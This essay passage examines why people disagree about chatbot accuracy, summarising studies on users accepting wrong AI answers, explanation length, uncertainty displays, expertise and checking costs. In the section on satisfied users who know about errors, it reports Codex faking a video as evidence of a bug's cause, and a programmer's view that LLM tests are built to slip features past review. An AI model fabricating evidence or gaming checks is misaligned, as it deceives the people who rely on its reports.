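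Tests can also give a much better impression of AI than daily work does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time in tests and in real work. Estimates derived from test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios depend on how Naam converted test scores into task lengths, but some gap is to be expected because test tasks usually come with clear instructions and everything needed to solve them. The developers in METR's first trial complained that AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project.

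We can't tell from these results whether capability is more or less uneven than it was in 2023. To find out, researchers would have to give each new generation of models the same broad set of tasks and see whether the success rates on different tasks moved closer together. Users' experiences could grow further apart even if models improved at every task. If the error rate fell from 40% to 5% on checkable tasks and from 80% to 50% on judgement tasks, people with judgement tasks would go from seeing twice as many errors as people with checkable ones to seeing ten times as many.

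Users are now most likely to get different results on tasks that models complete about half the time. If two OpenAI researchers each gave an agent a randomly chosen task from the two-to-four-hour group, only one of the tasks would succeed in about 50% of cases. If both tasks were checks on training runs, this figure would be about 33%. Such differences would even out over many tasks if both researchers had the same mix, but they would last if one mostly had well-defined problems and the other mostly had to decide which problems were worth solving.

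## How people check answers, and what they count as good

Critics of chatbots often suspect that satisfied users miss the errors. Researchers can test this by deliberately giving people wrong answers and counting how many accept them.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

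In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven problems. A third of them worked alone, and the others could consult a GPT-4o chatbot shown beside each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation.

Participants consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the problems. When they did, they accepted 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender".

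People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Their confidence averaged 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, and it did not fall significantly when the chatbot happened to give them more wrong answers.

If rejecting a wrong answer counts as noticing an error, these users noticed about 20% of the errors. A chatbot that was wrong half the time would therefore have seemed wrong to them about 10% of the time, or 14% if we include the right answers they rejected.

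As critics suspect, people who trusted AI more also accepted more of its wrong answers. Trust may have made them careless, but they rated their trust after doing the problems, so catching errors may instead have made others less trusting.

But ordinary users probably miss fewer than 80% of errors. The problems were trick questions, and people working alone got them wrong more than half the time, so many of the participants who accepted a wrong answer would have made the same mistake without help.

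People also checked answers better when they had incentives and feedback. In another of the experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among participants who got neither, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Programmers often get immediate feedback when they run their code.

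### Longer answers and more confident wording

People who can't check an answer may judge it by how it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 Americans answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. Each person read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was right. The researchers had chosen questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time.

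To measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues used

AUC = probability that a random right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one

On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1, participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' own probabilities, which users normally don't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

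A score of 0.59 gives people little protection against wrong answers. Suppose a person's confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of the same width. If they are suspicious enough to question 20% of the right answers, they will question only about 30% of the wrong ones. With a score of 0.75, they would question about 54% of the wrong ones.

In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation). A company could therefore make a chatbot seem more accurate by making its explanations longer.

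Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may encourage this. Companies train models partly on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

People also had less confidence in an answer that began "I am not sure". When the wording matched the model's own probability of being right, people became better at recognising wrong answers, but they didn't choose the right answer more often because they didn't know enough to replace the wrong ones.

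### Showing people where a model is unsure

Displaying a chatbot's uncertainty more precisely can change how people check its answers without making their own answers more accurate. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested 192 university graduates who didn't work in medicine on eight difficult medical questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4o mini and could follow its links or search Google on the same page. Half of the GPT-4o mini answers were wrong.

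A quarter of the participants saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or shading on each word where the model's output was uncertain.

Shaded words made people more likely to agree with the model (73%, compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty information). Scores for each step didn't change agreement, but they made people check less. People who saw the scores clicked a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. One explained that the AI tool already seemed to have summarised the key information.

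The four groups got between 62% and 66% of their final answers right, with no significant differences between them. One likely reason is that models are often overconfident about wrong answers, so their confidence scores were a poor guide. Checking didn't reliably help either. One participant reported verifying the information carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of the questions wrong.

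Some participants said they checked answers because chatbots had given them wrong ones before. This habit could turn a small difference in luck into a lasting difference of opinion. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and two people each check ten of them. There is a 45% chance that exactly one of them finds any errors. If that person then checks half of their next 200 answers while the other stops checking, the first will find about ten more errors and the other will find none.

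### Experts and beginners with the same answers

To find out how much expertise helps, researchers have to give experts and beginners the same wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes one such experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

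| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists answered correctly more than twice as often as the least experienced, but less than half the time. The suggestions were simple categories rather than text from an LLM, so we can't tell from this experiment how a fluent explanation would have affected the radiologists.

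*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI explanations by asking 623 members of the public whether moles in photographs were cancerous. An image-recognition program suggested an answer, and some participants also saw an explanation written by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images.

With these explanations, correct suggestions raised people's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by 21.1. Without explanations, the gain was 8.6 points and the loss was 14.6. The explanations made people follow both correct and wrong suggestions more closely.

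The participants still benefited overall, because each of them saw ten right suggestions and only two wrong ones:

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 ≈ 7.7 percentage points

On these figures, the suggestions would help if more than about 61% were right. People can therefore be bad at spotting a program's errors and still have good reason to be satisfied with it.

In the same study, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students tried to identify skin diseases from photographs, a harder task. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, wrong advice didn't reduce the physicians' accuracy, but the students were noticeably more likely to follow it. The physicians' accuracy couldn't fall much, since without AI they named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. The comparison with students is better evidence that experience helps, because both groups did the same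 task.

But even physicians deferred more to the AI if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a similar result with trainee teachers. Someone who asks a chatbot before thinking about a question may therefore notice fewer errors than an equally knowledgeable person who thinks first.

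Experts also miss many errors when their only job is to check. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed ratings that a system of three LLM agents had given to teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted, including 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

Training people to use AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult error-free suggestions.

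The earlier example of users A and B assumed that one person might catch 20% of errors and another 90%. The gap between the least and most experienced radiologists was about half as large in relative terms. Differences in checking probably explain a substantial part of the disagreement about accuracy, but expertise alone may explain less than the example suggests.

### How people describe their own checking

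Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People who were more confident in AI for a task reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in themselves reported more.

This fits the idea that satisfied users check less, but it relies on what people said about their own thinking. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and people may be no better at judging how carefully they check. The survey also can't show whether confidence makes people check less or whether they became confident after checking many answers and finding few errors.

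*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports on interviews with doctors in Germany who were training as general practitioners. One said of AI's answers, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Most of the trainees had encountered false information, contradictions or invented references, but a few said they rarely or never had. We can't tell from the interviews alone whether those few had asked easier questions or missed more errors.

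How much people check also depends on how hard checking is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research on medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. This supports the earlier suggestion that people with difficult tasks may miss many of the extra errors in the answers they get.

### Missing an error and not minding it

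Some satisfied users know about the errors. Dan Luu, who ran the repeated programming tests described earlier, began using agents more heavily after discovering that OpenAI's Codex had fabricated evidence. Luu had asked Codex to find the change that introduced a bug into a program. After several wrong guesses, Codex named a plausible change and produced a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had faked the video in an artificial environment.

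Luu also looked into a disagreement about software tests, which are small programs that check whether other code works. Some programmers said that LLMs were amazingly good at writing tests. Luu asked why and found that these programmers had done almost no testing before, so any tests were a large improvement.

Em Chu works on a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. An error in a compiler can break every program it translates, so its tests have to be thorough. Chu thought LLMs wrote tests just "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review" and were painfully bad at coming up with the unusual cases that expose bugs.

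Even if the enthusiasts and Chu had agreed about every line of a test, they could have rated it differently because they were comparing it with different alternatives. People who had rarely written tests may also have been less able to see which cases were missing, so it is hard to tell whether they missed errors, had lower standards, or both. Luu doesn't say how many of these conversations there were, and people who cared about testing may have been more likely to discuss it with Luu.

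Luu's own opinion combines both views. Luu finds LLMs bad at designing fuzzers, which are programs that test software by running it on huge numbers of random inputs. LLM-written fuzzers leave out cases that even a hurried person would include. But they still find real bugs within minutes on most projects, so Luu recommends them.

Even specialists can disagree about what counts as an error. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), a developer and subject experts assessed an LLM's answers to questions about research papers. Of the 49 kinds of error they identified, 20 were on both lists, 14 were only on the developer's, and 15 were only on the experts'. In one case, the model gave only generic differences between older and newer studies and missed the main advance in method. A reader who only wanted true statements might have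 accepted that answer.

### When an unreliable model is worth using

Whether errors bother someone depends partly on how cheaply they can find them. The average time that a chatbot saves per answer is roughly

time saved = pS − c − (1 − p)mH

Here p is the chance that the answer is right, S is the time a right answer saves, and c is the time it takes to get and check an answer. The last term is the time lost to missed errors, where m is the share of wrong answers the user misses and H is the time lost to each missed error.

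Suppose that a right answer saves 30 minutes, getting and checking any answer takes one minute, and a missed error wastes five hours. A programmer whose automatic tests catch 98% of errors will save almost four minutes per answer with a model that is right only 30% of the time. An office worker who misses 80% of errors will save only two minutes per answer with a model that is right 90% of the time. The office worker will also overestimate the saving, which may look like 26 minutes per answer until the missed errors cause trouble.

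The programmer could complain that the model is usually wrong and still recommend it, because checking an answer takes only a minute. If checking took 15 minutes, the model would waste the programmer's time, even with the same error rate.

One of Luu's examples shows how much checks can matter. Anthropic had used Mythos, its restricted model, to look for security flaws in other companies' software. Dennis Snell, a programmer at one of those companies, spent a day sorting through the reports, which mixed real flaws with many false alarms. Luu used a model that was probably somewhat weaker, but had other AI agents repeatedly test each supposed bug before a person saw it. Luu got a steady supply of real bugs and no known false alarms.

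### Gell-Mann amnesia

In a 2002 talk, the novelist Michael Crichton described how readers find a newspaper article full of mistakes when they know the subject well, then turn the page and believe the next article, on a subject they know little about. He called this the "Gell-Mann amnesia effect" after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it.

People may notice a chatbot's errors in their own field without becoming more suspicious of its answers in other fields. This could explain how someone can complain about a chatbot's mistakes at work and still rely on it for advice about health or law.

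Some evidence supports the first part of this idea. Experienced radiologists resisted more wrong suggestions than beginners did. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025), most of the 25 people interviewed about ChatGPT said they could judge its accuracy on familiar subjects, while others relied on outside checks.

Feeling knowledgeable about a topic may not be enough to spot a chatbot's mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% and those who rated it below 50% did not differ significantly in how well they recognised GPT-3.5's wrong answers. Few participants were experts, since they typically expected to get only 30% to 45% of the questions in a topic right.

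In experiments by Vafa and colleagues, people who saw an LLM answer one question usually didn't change their expectations of how it would answer another, randomly chosen question. This can be reasonable when a model is good at some subjects and bad at others.

People also tend to ask harder questions in their own field. Suppose a biologist asks a chatbot difficult questions about biology and simple ones about everything else. The chatbot gets 20% of the biology questions wrong, and the biologist catches 90% of those errors. It gets 5% of the other questions wrong, and the biologist catches 20% of those. The biologist will notice errors in 18% of the answers about biology and 1% of the others. The chatbot will seem to make errors 18 times as often in biology, when it actually makes them four times as often.

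Researchers could test the idea directly by giving experts from several fields the same set of answers, covering all of their fields, with the same difficulty and share of errors in each. They could then ask every expert how many errors the answers in each field contained, and see whether finding errors in their own field made experts lower their estimates of accuracy in the others.

### Rejecting good answers

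People who doubt a chatbot's answers make mistakes too. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who had the chatbot rejected between 7% and 20% of its right answers when they had no time limit. With 30 seconds per problem, they did not follow about a third of its right answers and 28% of its wrong ones, although some participants probably ran out of time.

Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues sometimes overruled the model on multiple-choice questions. On those questions, 33% of their answers were right, compared with 39% of the model's. They would have done slightly better if they had never overruled it.

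The physicians in the skin-disease study also left much of the AI's good advice unused. Its suggestions were right in about 79% of cases, but with its help the physicians named the right disease first in only about 33%. Even with three guesses, they included it only about 60% of the time. The physicians who resisted wrong advice would have scored much higher if they had copied every suggestion.

Failing to use a chatbot's good advice may be a more general problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although the model did well by itself. But PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* mentions a follow-up in which physicians with AI did about as well as AI alone, so physicians don't always fail to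 use its advice.

When a user rejects a right answer, they may remember it as one of the chatbot's errors. The share of answers that a user believes to be wrong is therefore

suspected error rate = ed + (1 − e)f

where e is the true error rate, d is the detection rate, and f is the share of right answers that the user wrongly rejects.

False alarms matter more as models improve. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If they judged a chatbot the same way, they would suspect errors in about 24% of its answers when its true error rate was 40%. If the true rate fell twentyfold, to 2%, the share they suspected would fall by only a little more than half, to about 11%, and more than nine in ten of those suspected errors would be right answers.

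Experts may also become stricter as errors become rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues asked people to pick out blue dots from a series that ranged from purple to blue. When blue dots became less common, people started calling purple ones blue. If the same happens with chatbots, an expert who used to complain about invented facts may complain just as often about awkward phrasing when invented facts become rare. Those complaints may be accurate, but their number would be a poor measure of how much the model had improved.

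A single mistake can also have too much influence on how accurate a user thinks a chatbot is. Shaw and Nave cite a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In the 2015 experiments, people often avoided the algorithm even after seeing it outperform a human forecaster. A person who reacts to a chatbot in the same way may distrust it for months because of one bad answer.
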